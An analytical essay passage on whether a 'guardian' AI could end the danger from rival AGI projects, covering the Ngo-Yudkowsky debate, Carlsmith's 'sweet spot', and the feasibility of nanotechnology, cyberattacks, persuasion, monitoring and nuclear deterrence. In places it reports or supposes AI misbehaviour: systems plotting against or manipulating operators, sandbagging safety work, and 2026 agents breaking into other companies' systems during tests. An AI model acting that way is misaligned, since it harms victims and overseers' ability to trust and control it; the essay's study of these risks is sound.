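Ngo suggested training an AI to prove theorems, perhaps with one system setting problems for another to solve. He expected it to go far beyond human ability without acquiring any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky conceded more on this candidate than on any other. He thought an AI might beat people at formal proofs by combining many shallow patterns with a deep search, directed by an outer program like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. He thought such a system would plausibly be much easier to build than a superhuman AI that was also agentic.

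He illustrated the concession with an imaginary bargain in which aliens would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. A fairly shallow AI could then plausibly save the world. But there are no such aliens, and Yudkowsky knew of no theorem whose proof would stop anyone from building an AGI. He drew a comparison with a rock, which he could make very safe but which could not save the world.

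Yudkowsky's concession implies that an AI could be far better than any human mathematician and still be below the danger threshold. It would also be below the usefulness threshold, however good its mathematics became, because it would lack the other abilities a guardian needs.

#### Science and plans

Ngo then asked about AIs that solve scientific problems. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science is harder to do safely than mathematics. People have to judge the answers, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it usually has to design experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences. An AI that only analysed data collected by others, such as the results of a particle collider, would avoid the last problem. Yudkowsky accepted that this might be less dangerous than active science, but again he couldn't see any pivotal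 act for which it would be enough.

Ngo also suggested limiting how long an AI could work coherently. Developers could train it on experiments lasting hours or days, and it might lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky considered this an obvious precaution, but he didn't think such precautions were enough. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000, roughly a tenfold increase. He wouldn't have been surprised by a hundredfold one. If an AI trained on one-day tasks generalised that far, it could pursue a plan for more than three months. Yudkowsky thought rivals might need only three months to catch up, so an AI that stayed coherent long enough to stop them might also stay coherent long enough to plot against its makers.

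Ngo also considered an AI that wrote plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky thought this might be slightly safer but that most of the danger was in the plan. A plan that could change the course of history would have to work despite obstacles, and its author would need to understand how people and institutions react. Soares compared such a plan to a laser that refocuses itself in fog. People trying to shut the AI down would be another obstacle, so its makers would want the plan to overcome every obstacle except those people. Ngo hoped that training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, which would be 100 hours if the design took 10,000.

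The most hopeful possibility Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed was an AI that designed nanotechnology without understanding people. Ngo asked how this differed from predicting how proteins fold, a problem on which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had recently made great progress. Yudkowsky said that if the problems were of the same kind, people might be able to do the job safely with AlphaFold's successor, but he didn't believe they were. In a later conversation, he explained that AlphaFold couldn't invent the new concepts that nanotechnology would require. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to make narrow systems do more of the work.

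#### Between the village idiot and Einstein

Ngo asked how far above human level an AI could get before it became dangerous, if its training had only taught it to answer questions and understand the world. Yudkowsky thought the difference between a "village idiot" and Einstein mattered here, though he usually regards it as very small compared with the range of possible minds. He thought an AGI at the village idiot's level, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He cited von Neumann, who had opinions about politics and helped develop utility theory, as a sign that great scientific minds tend not to stay confined to their speciality.

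Yudkowsky also thought that a guardian would have to be more capable than Einstein. It would need to be noticeably better than people at nanoengineering to carry out a large enough pivotal act. If human ability were enough, he would be trying to gather the smartest people alive to do it themselves. He couldn't think of anything that someone barely smarter than a human could do to end the danger, apart from building an aligned AI. His estimates therefore put the start of serious danger at roughly the level of the best human scientists, and usefulness somewhere above it. These estimates concern the quality of one mind. The calculations about teams of von Neumanns suggest that numbers and speed could make up for a lack of quality, but greater numbers and speed would also make a misaligned system more dangerous.

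Ngo set out his expectations later that month in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. AIs had already mastered chess, Go and protein folding while remaining far less general than people had thought necessary. He expected the same to happen with theorem-proving, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of scientific research before anyone built an AGI. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before the world ended. He was less willing to accept that an AI could design nanomachinery by then, and he thought it was no coincidence that, of the two, only nanomachinery could lead to a pivotal act.

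Ngo supported his view by imagining a species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence that was as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to surviving in forests. He claimed that it would be better than people at scientific research. If he is right, training matters more than general intelligence, and developers could get great scientific ability without much ability to seize power. Nobody can breed such a species to test the claim. Beth Barnes, who read his draft, doubted the comparison. She thought that predicting the world might have much more in common with influencing it than surviving among chimpanzees has with doing science.

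In their later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far the research ability of narrow AI would go. Ngo argued that village idiots and Einsteins have very similar brains, so it would be surprising if that ability stopped exactly between them. Yudkowsky suspected that it would stop below the village idiot. He admitted that the range between the two might be wider than he used to think, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to world-beating. He still thought it would be weird for AIs to spend a long time able to talk like people and run their own companies but not much good at science.

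They also disagreed about gradual change. Yudkowsky argued that a system whose overall progress looks smooth often contains thresholds, as human history did when people developed communication or culture. Ngo replied that people would do whatever AIs couldn't, which would spread out the effects of each new ability. Yudkowsky accepted something like this, and it was one reason he expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it could bypass human workers altogether. He thought companies would take the easy profits from adding AI to a mostly human business and wouldn't attempt anything more ambitious. On this view, AI would become gradually more useful without getting near the usefulness threshold.

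#### Monitoring and persuasion

Two of Ngo's other candidates needed much less invention. An AI could help monitor every potential AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without fearing that the other was racing in secret. It could also provide arguments or demonstrations that would frighten the world's leaders into restricting AI. Yudkowsky replied that monitoring was either politically impossible or, in any form that governments would accept, too weak to prevent disaster once the knowledge had spread. He added that the AI would do little of the work, and asked why people weren't already doing it. He described arguments compelling enough to persuade leaders this way as superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align.

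The objection to persuasion is too broad, because a demonstration can persuade people by being true and repeatable. If researchers used an AI to find reliable ways of making a rival's model deceive its users, officials could watch the deception happen without having to trust the AI that found the methods. Ngo expected the case for alignment to become much stronger as people discovered more compelling examples of misalignment. Whether leaders would respond strongly enough is a political question that a more capable AI might not be able to answer.

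### Many contributions in place of one act

Christiano thinks it is a mistake to look for a single pivotal act. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he lists several ways aligned AIs could reduce the danger from an unaligned one, none of which would have to be decisive on its own. They could advance alignment research and demonstrate the risk convincingly. They could also use up the easy opportunities to gain money, computers or influence (the "free energy") that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively.

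Christiano expects AI to help with alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He thinks AIs will be able to make small contributions by suggesting ideas, noticing problems and proposing changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can do that, he expects them to be able to greatly accelerate alignment research too. He also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check the work, arguing that in almost every field of research and development it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. That is a good reason to expect some help from AI, but the comparison may not fully hold, because engineers rarely have to wonder whether a proposed design is a deliberate attempt to deceive them.

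Christiano also responds to the argument that a guardian would have to succeed at an enormous task after practising only on small ones. He expects early AIs to carry out impressive projects by combining many small tasks like those in their training, at first with a lot of people involved. A project to find hidden data centres, for example, could consist of reading shipping records, comparing satellite pictures and interviewing suppliers, all of which an AI could practise. Deciding what to do when the results conflict might be harder.

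Christiano also objects on political grounds. Some pivotal acts would give one company overwhelming power, which it would use only to impose a limited rule, such as a restriction on powerful computers. But the company could also use that power to dictate a new world order, and Christiano thinks states would correctly see that power as a threat to their existence. He thinks people are more likely to get such a rule adopted by ordinary political means, although that would be an unusual success by historical standards.

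In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch makes a related distinction between the outcome people want, an end to the danger, and the process that achieves it. Many people and institutions might end the danger together, without any one of them forcing that outcome on the rest. Each AI would then have less to do, and developers would have less reason to give any one AI enough power to act alone. But many participants would have to keep cooperating, whereas a single actor could carry out a pivotal act.

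#### Carlsmith's sweet spot

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called this kind of gradual improvement a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He wants people to use AI to get better at making AI safe, judging how dangerous it is, and holding back its development when necessary. AIs could test other AIs, find and repair software weaknesses, look for rogue systems, help governments negotiate, and design ways to check whether everyone is keeping an agreement.

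Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to radically improve those three abilities but have no way to disempower humanity, given the measures people have taken to prevent it. The capability condition is easier to meet than the usefulness threshold, because the AIs don't have to end the danger by themselves. The safety condition is easier to meet than passive safety, because good defences can help make the AIs harmless. The sweet spot could therefore exist even if Yudkowsky is right that there is no weak pivotal act.

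There might be no stage at which AI is useful enough but not yet dangerous, or AI might pass through it too quickly. Carlsmith takes both possibilities seriously, and notes that AI might even become able to disempower humanity before it becomes able to help. It is also possible that AIs will have the necessary abilities but people won't be able to get the work out of them. People may be unable to judge whether the work is good, or AIs that want power may deliberately do safety work badly while doing other research well. Carlsmith also worries that AI could automate the research that makes AI more capable long before it could automate safety research.

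If AI speeds up safety research and other AI research equally, safety researchers get no more done before AI leaves the sweet spot. Suppose that AI would take eight months to pass through the sweet spot at today's rate of progress, and that making the next stage safe would take 60 months of work at today's pace. If AI speeds up both kinds of research fivefold, it passes through the sweet spot in 1.6 months, and safety researchers still do only eight months' worth of work in that time. To finish in time, they would need AI to speed up their work 7.5 times as much as it speeds up other AI research.

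Developers could instead pause inside the sweet spot. If safety research ran five times as fast as today, the remaining 52 months of work would take a little over ten months. A pause before AI could help would have to last the full 52 months. Carlsmith therefore thinks that if people can hold back AI development only for a limited time, they may gain most by pausing in the sweet spot. He admits that people would be right to doubt developers who race toward dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment. Earlier pauses might also make later ones easier by giving governments practice.

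### The last reckless project

These contributions don't resolve Yudkowsky's worry that too many groups will be able to build a dangerous AGI soon after the first one does. Better alignment research protects people only from the developers who use it, so somebody would still have to stop every developer who ignored it.

The risk grows with the number of projects. If twenty projects each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 64%. If better methods cut each project's risk to 1%, the chance would fall to about 18%. Contributions that aren't pivotal could therefore reduce the risk greatly, but the total would still rise as more projects started.

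A commenter on Carlsmith's essay made a similar point about his diagrams. The diagrams show one developer's AI getting more capable and one limit on what that developer can make safely, but every developer has its own limit, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed multiple developers in an earlier essay and had kept the diagrams simple on purpose.

Supporters of the gradual approach can answer that stopping the last project doesn't have to be one AI's job. Carlsmith's list of uses for AI includes monitoring devices on chips, inspections that protect trade secrets, and hacking operations to shut down dangerous projects. Governments would stop the projects, and AI would make this cheaper and more reliable. Better defences would also reduce the harm that a reckless project could do. If other AIs had already secured most of the world's networks,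 a newly built misaligned AI would need to be more capable to seize the same number of computers, which would raise the danger threshold for every project. This answer depends on defenders keeping up with attackers in every important area, which Scher and colleagues consider very unlikely.

It also depends on governments being willing to act. In his written case, Ngo guessed that stopping any country other than the United States and China from becoming a leader in AI would take about as much competent effort as banning chemical and biological weapons, and that enforcing a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy would take about as much as fighting climate change. Yudkowsky thought that even the first would take an effort closer to that of the First World War, because AI is profitable and America's own allies wouldn't want to give it up.

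Ngo thought governments and society would probably make as much competent effort to reduce AI risk as they had against COVID-19. He thought an effort as great as the one against climate change was plausible but not likely. After comparing this with what his proposals required, he decided he had been too optimistic about governments and raised his estimate of the risk from AI. He had also found Yudkowsky's arguments about goal-directed thinking less convincing than he had expected, so the exchange changed his views on politics more than on whether useful AIs must be dangerous.

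If many institutions share the work, each AI can be less capable, but the institutions need more determination. Someone who trusts governments to stop the last project can accept a fairly low usefulness threshold, while someone who doesn't will want an AI capable enough to stop it without their help. Such an AI is much more likely to be above the danger threshold.

### The predictions of 2021 in the light of 2026

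Ngo and Yudkowsky were both right that AI would become good at mathematics early. In their later conversation, Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", and Yudkowsky also thought it was shallower than science. In July 2025, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. General models have become much stronger mathematicians since. This success doesn't settle their disagreement, because neither expected mathematics to be the obstacle.

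Yudkowsky described a safe AI mathematician as a shallow system that searched for formal proofs and knew little else. Developers instead got strong mathematics from models that also write software and discuss politics, though nobody has shown that a specialist would have failed. The success of these general models weakens the hope that useful systems will be safe because they are narrow. It is also some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that abilities tend to come together, although developers deliberately trained these models on many subjects.

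There is also less reason now to share Ngo's hope that research systems would have little agency. Ngo thought most of the danger would come from AIs that learned by pursuing long-term goals in rich environments. He expected those to be a long way off, and AIs that learned from shorter, bounded tasks to change the situation first. By 2026, AI agents could complete long software tasks and had broken into other companies' computers without their makers intending it, so agents can do harm without staying coherent for months. But a break-in is far from taking over the world, and these incidents don't show that AI has crossed the danger threshold.

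The uneven results of METR's tests in November 2026 also support Ngo's view that some abilities can develop well ahead of others. Yudkowsky had thought it would be weird for AIs to be good at conversation and business for a long time while remaining poor at science. Today's models don't fit that description exactly, because they are good at some parts of science and poor at others. How long this unevenness lasts will matter more than whether it has existed.

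METR found that the growth rate of Anthropic's benchmark scores had nearly doubled. If AI had caused all of that increase, AI would nearly have reached the point at which Christiano expected it to be greatly accelerating alignment research. But more computing power or better ideas from Anthropic's staff could have caused some of the increase, and faster growth in scores doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Naam's data on real research tasks also suggest a smaller effect.

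Safety work shows less sign of a matching acceleration. Carlsmith hoped to automate the design of tests for other AIs, among other jobs, but METR's staff considered none of the models' test designs useful. This result supports his worry that AI will speed up ordinary AI research first, and Yudkowsky's remark that science is harder than mathematics because people have to judge the answers. But it covers only one kind of safety work at one time, and AI may already be more helpful with jobs such as searching for software errors or running experiments that people have designed.

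Developers' risk assessments are mainly about the danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic test new models for abilities such as helping people make biological weapons, hacking, and automating AI research. A company that releases a model after these tests is in effect claiming that its safeguards keep the model from causing a catastrophe, which resembles Carlsmith's second condition. The claim is only as reliable as the tests. If Anthropic did discover its Mythos model's hacking ability by accident, as Yudkowsky and colleagues report, a dangerous skill can appear before a company expects it. The assessments also don't measure whether a model could help to stop every rival, so even a perfect one would leave the usefulness threshold unknown.

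Yudkowsky also thought it very unlikely that even GPT-5 would write sound, correct scientific papers if it was simply GPT-3 with more layers and more training. Events haven't tested this prediction, because developers changed the method as well as the size, training models with rewards for solving problems. If such models do good science, we couldn't tell why from the papers alone. Large numbers of shallow thoughts may be enough, which Yudkowsky called an imaginable surprise, or the new training may have taught the models to think more deeply, which on his view would make them more dangerous.

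Nobody has publicly tried to stop rival projects with an AI, so there is no direct evidence of how capable it would need to be. Researchers also can't safely test how capable an AI must be to become dangerous, since a full test would be a catastrophe. They could measure whether AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. METR's investigation of Anthropic covers only the effect on capabilities research, at one company.

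## What each way of stopping rivals demands

People who talk about thresholds assume that a more intelligent AI would be better at stopping rivals. Some critics doubt this because they think a guardian would soon run out of problems that thinking can solve, and would then have to wait for parts, factories, permission or a change of government policy. If they are right, a company with a brilliant AI could still lose to a rival six months behind it. Whether they are right depends on the method the guardian uses. It could invent a new physical technology, disable rivals' computers, persuade governments to act, or monitor rivals and call for the use of force when they break the rules.

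### New physical technology

The nanomachines in Yudkowsky's GPU example would find the chips, destroy them and keep destroying new ones, so they would do three of the four parts of the job. But they would be extremely hard to invent. Bensinger and his colleague gave even their five teams of von Neumanns only a 50% chance of developing decisive nanotechnology in 25 years.

An engineer with experience of both hardware and software argued in an online discussion that inventing nanomachines would be the smaller part of the work. In the systems this engineer had worked on, coming up with a solution probably took less than 1% of the effort, and the rest went into building it, finding out why it didn't work and fixing it. Besides the nanomachines, the AI would have to design their power supplies and processors, the machines that make those parts, and the machines that assemble them. Using somebody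 else's chip factory would give the designs away, so the team would need its own factory, full of custom equipment.

The engineer said that standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the global chip shortage, that some took more than a year during it, and that a chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw material to finished product. If each round of building and testing takes 26 weeks, with 12 for components and 14 for chips, and the AI thinks instantly, a team six months ahead of its rival has time for one round and a team two years ahead has time for four. Most complicated machines need more than one round.

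A guardian that took over an existing factory to save time would still need people. According to the engineer, no factory on Earth runs entirely without them, and even a highly automated one makes only the products it is set up for until someone adjusts the machinery. Even if the AI could simulate reality so well that its first design was correct, human contractors would still connect some of the parts wrongly, and the team would spend months finding the mistakes. A perfect simulation would also need a better theory of physics than anyone has, and the AI might have to run experiments to get one.

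These are good reasons to expect delay, but they don't establish its length. The 1% covers only the first idea, and much of the remaining 99% is also thinking, such as working out why a prototype failed. An AI that diagnosed faults in minutes might need far fewer rounds than a human team. The waiting times also come from the electronics industry, while Bensinger's estimate was about machinery like that of living cells, which might not need a chip factory at all, although its designers would still have to do experiments. Aschenbrenner's robots that build robot factories would also shorten the delays, once somebody had built the first ones.

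The engineer's point about secrecy holds even if the work goes quickly. A factory like this would cost billions of dollars, and technicians talk. Competitors would poach the staff, and governments would ask questions. The guardian's makers would therefore face opposition before their technology worked.

Opposition would be worse after they used it. Another participant in the same discussion argued that every government on Earth would treat a team that destroyed the world's GPUs as an enemy. Unless the team could defend itself against all their armed forces, the governments would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and carry on in a more hostile world. The team might also have to become a government to keep society from collapsing. Someone replied that nanomachines could be very hard to eradicate, in which case they would keep working after their makers were dead or in prison. That would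 stop governments from rebuilding, but it would leave the world with a weapon that nobody could correct.

If the nanomachines stopped working, rivals would need years to replace the chips, much longer than they would need to recover from most cyberattacks. But this route requires strongly superhuman research, a factory, and enough time to use it.

### Disabling rivals' computers

A cyberattack needs no factory, and AI systems are already good at finding and using weaknesses in software. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished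 it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, based on industrial equipment.

By May the institute had tested a newer version of the same model. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it reported that this version completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that models' 80% time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Both newer models then beat that trend. They succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so the institute couldn't tell how much further their abilities went.

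The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have. Mythos Preview started with access to the network and wasn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems without help, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

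Ten attempts also give only a very rough estimate of a system's reliability. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If the rate were 60% and a guardian had to take over ten rival networks, its chance of taking them all on the first try would be about 0.6%. With three tries at each, the chance would be about 52%. But that assumes the later tries are as easy as the first, as they were in the tests, where failure had no consequences. A real company that notices a failed attack can disconnect its machines and warn the other nine.

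In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI classified its model GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it has put at that level. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a protected web browser and in an operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

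This is strong evidence that a model can do some of what a guardian would need, although the judgement comes from the company that built it. It doesn't show that Astra could shut down a well-defended AI laboratory. Unlike a browser, a laboratory has security staff who investigate alarms, and it may have AIs at least as capable as the attacker's. The same ability also helps defenders. During one test Astra found two previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers fix the flaws, rival projects that use the software will be safer too.

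#### Why a breach doesn't stop a project

In one of the unplanned break-ins of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later recreated the conditions to see whether its models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Sol is the weaker model, so such incidents depend on a model's inclinations as well as its ability.

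None of this shows that an AI could put an organisation out of action for years. After a break-in, a company still has its staff, its buildings and whatever it keeps offline, and it can repair the flaw and restore its data from backups. In this case the clearest interruption to AI development was at OpenAI, which paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its security. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week delay leaves a developer about 8% less capable than it would have been.

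A guardian that tried to do lasting damage would face more obstacles. The engineer who criticised nanotechnology also compared this route with Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The engineer estimated that it damaged about a tenth of them, even though its makers knew exactly which equipment they were attacking and probably used the resources of two countries. A guardian would have to reach every rival, each with different systems, including some that aren't connected to the internet. Even if it ruined every processor in use, companies would still have spares in storage.

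An AI could outdo the makers of Stuxnet by preparing hundreds of different attacks at once, and the 2026 tests suggest that preparing attacks is becoming much cheaper. But the guardian would have to keep finding new ones. Barnett and Scher point out that sabotage may stop working in the long run, as each side uses up its methods and strengthens its defences. If a rival needs a month to recover from each attack and learns from it, the guardian must succeed every month against a target that keeps getting harder.

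Hacking can reveal hidden projects and stop a project for a while, but it does little to keep it stopped. Rivals would usually recover in days or weeks, or in months if they lost a training run that they couldn't restore. Hacking may provoke a milder reaction than an air strike, especially if nobody can prove who was responsible, but a campaign that kept every AI laboratory in the world offline would not stay anonymous for long.

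### Persuading publics and governments

A guardian that persuaded governments to ban dangerous AI would leave enforcement to the police. This would deal with the reaction better than a secret attack would, because the authorities would be on the guardian's side. It would do less to find hidden projects, although it might encourage people who work on them to come forward.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a written conversation with a persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

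The researchers compared AIs with three groups of human persuaders: 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with more than 1,000 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. To give the debaters a good chance, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered a £1,000 prize. Compared with the control group, the online workers moved people by 4.7 points, the tournament performers by 7.2, the debaters by 8.3 and the AIs by 12.9. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, against 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

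The AIs won by giving people more information in the same time. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did exactly as well as debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool based on the AI that had beaten them. On this evidence, the AIs don't have a superhuman understanding of human psychology, so their advantage is less alarming than the manipulation Yudkowsky had in mind.

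#### From opinions to laws

A guardian would need people to act on their opinions. The last of the four experiments measured this with real donations to the charity Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between an AI's effects on opinions and its effects on behaviour. Telling the AI to give people information was among the most effective ways to change their views but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. An AI might therefore win most of its arguments about AI risk without getting many people to write to their representatives.

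The effects also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

It matters less that persuasion fades if the guardian needs public support only until a law passes, because the law stays in force after people stop thinking about it. But a ban that must last for decades has to survive many elections, and companies that wanted it repealed would have persuasive AIs of their own. No experiment has measured what happens when both sides use them. Persuasion also leaves developers with their chips, models and staff, so they could resume work almost at once if a government lifted its ban.

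The guardian could easily talk to enough people. Fourteen-minute conversations with 50 million voters would take about 11.7 million hours, which 50,000 copies of an AI could finish in ten days. But the voters would have to agree to talk to it. The people in these experiments were taking part in a study, whereas most voters would probably ignore a message from an unknown AI about nuclear-style inspections of data centres. A company with a popular chatbot could reach them more easily, but only by using its product for a political campaign that its customers hadn't asked for.

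Reaching the decision-makers would be harder still. Heads of government have advisers, rivals and interests of their own, and they don't often settle policy in a 15-minute conversation with a stranger. The engineer quoted earlier found it hard to imagine an American media campaign shutting down research funded by the Chinese state.

Some people doubt that better arguments are what governments lack. In the same discussion, one researcher pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or bacterium in ways that can make it more dangerous. People have proposed plenty of rules for it, and experiments have produced alarming results, yet the world hasn't banned it. The researcher expected AI to be a harder case, because its dangers are less obvious and there is far more money to be made from it.

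Others thought the comparison was too pessimistic. One suggested that gain-of-function research frightens individuals more than it threatens governments, while a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten the state. Someone replied that disease threatens states too, since the COVID-19 pandemic strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China. Another participant vaguely remembered that leading biosecurity specialists hadn't put much effort into a ban because they saw easier ways to make progress. If so, we can learn little from the example about what a determined campaign could achieve.

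A persuasive guardian therefore needs only abilities that AI systems already have in some form, plus an audience and governments that are close to acting. The bills and calls for a pause in the autumn of 2026 show some movement, which many good arguments might speed up. There is no evidence that any AI could change the minds of governments that are strongly opposed.

### Monitoring backed by force

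If governments agree to restrict AI, a guardian could help enforce the rules by checking what computers are doing, and officials would close sites that broke the rules. This approach can stop every rival project, but only if the guardian has permission to inspect the computers and someone is willing to act on what it finds.

An AI that inspects rivals might not have to be very intelligent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes AI inspectors that would examine code and commands at a data centre and report only whether it was building a dangerous new model. Human inspectors would be less safe, because they might remember a company's secrets and pass them on. Barnett and Scher similarly suggest using AI monitors for surveillance in general, then erasing their memories. In both cases the AI's advantage over a person is that it can forget, which doesn't take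 great intelligence. But it would need to be hard to fool, since the company's own AI might have prepared the code for inspection.

Inspectors must also be able to recognise a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this, arguing that inspections have worked best for weapons that look very different from civilian technology and play little part in the ordinary economy. They expect a superintelligence project to be like that, but recent releases make this doubtful. OpenAI broadly released Astra two days after classifying it as Critical, though it restricted the most advanced cyber functions, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). One model can be both an ordinary product and the most dangerous system its maker has released, so an inspector couldn't separate civilian from military AI by looking only at what a company sells.

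Barnett and Scher use the term "breakout time" for how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Other countries have to find the project and stop it within that time. Suppose they need six months to do both, and a hidden cluster of chips would need 36 months to train a forbidden model. They would have plenty of time. But if the computation required falls by two-thirds each year, as in the research that Scher and colleagues cite, the same cluster would need 12 months if it started a year later. If it started two years later, it would need only 4 months, and the same six-month response would be too slow.

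Governments could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories. Barnett and Scher compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which signatories scrapped existing warships. They warn that AIs able to automate AI research could make the breakout time very short even on limited hardware. Countries might then have to delete those AIs, and it would be hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

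A rival's recovery time would depend on what the authorities took away. If they seized its chips and closed its data centre, it would have to replace them in secret, which could take years under strict controls. If they only fined it, it could start again the same day. A guardian could tell officials which sites to close but couldn't make them do it.

Without an agreement, monitoring relies on spying. According to Barnett and Scher, security at AI projects would then have to be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for other countries to keep watch on the projects. A guardian that helped its makers improve their own security would make their rivals more nervous, and one that helped everyone do so would make secret projects easier to hide.

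### States with nuclear weapons

A guardian may be able to ignore a small company's protests, but a state with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy the country of the guardian's makers. The state can therefore protect a rival project even if the guardian is far better than the state's own AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers can already disable each other's AI projects without a guardian AI. They describe a series of increasingly serious actions, starting with spying, then secret sabotage of training, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical attacks on the buildings, and finally threats of a wider conflict. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because the milder forms of sabotage are relatively easy.

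They also argue that a state couldn't protect a large project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, adding several years, and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, an employee or a hacker could sabotage it from inside, and a rival state could attack during construction or threaten something else the state values.

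If this is right, stopping a large, visible project takes no superhuman ability. Ordinary AI data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, and replacing a destroyed one would probably take a year or more, depending on how soon the owner could get new chips. But the argument doesn't apply to small hidden projects, and a large project to build a guardian would be as easy to hit as the projects the guardian was meant to stop.

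It is less clear whether states would use these powers. Barnett and Scher list sabotage of the Iranian, North Korean and Nazi German nuclear programmes as precedents, but they note that measures as drastic as destroying data centres have usually happened in wartime. The North Korean case suggests that a state with nuclear weapons won't necessarily use them in response to sabotage. A superpower might react more strongly if it believed that losing its AI projects meant losing its independence.

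#### Whether an AI could prevent retaliation

A guardian could ignore nuclear threats only if it could prevent nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues call a military advantage "subnuclear dominance" if a state could overwhelm its enemies' infrastructure or conventional forces but not stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons, and a "strategic monopoly" if it could also prevent that retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might one day reveal the positions of submarines, locate mobile missile launchers, confuse an enemy about what was happening, or produce effective missile defences. No one has shown that an AI can do any of these things.

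Any such system would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 100 warheads that could survive a first attack, and the guardian has a 99% chance of stopping each one independently. There is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through. To have a 95% chance of stopping all of them, the guardian would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each one, or 99.995% if there were 1,000 warheads. It would also have to be confident in those numbers without having tested the system against a real launch. Katzke and Futerman think the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to lose a major city to do it, and a guardian's makers would presumably be just as unwilling.

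Nuclear powers also design their forces to make this difficult. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive a first strike. Some of the largest and best-funded organisations have spent decades trying to find each other's submarines and intercept each other's missiles, and every major nuclear power still relies on being able to retaliate. Large human organisations can, by definition, match a mildly superhuman AI, so one is unlikely to solve the problem quickly. A strongly superhuman AI might find a method they had missed, but it would still need sensors, interceptors or other equipment in the right places, and the other side would see at least some of it being built.

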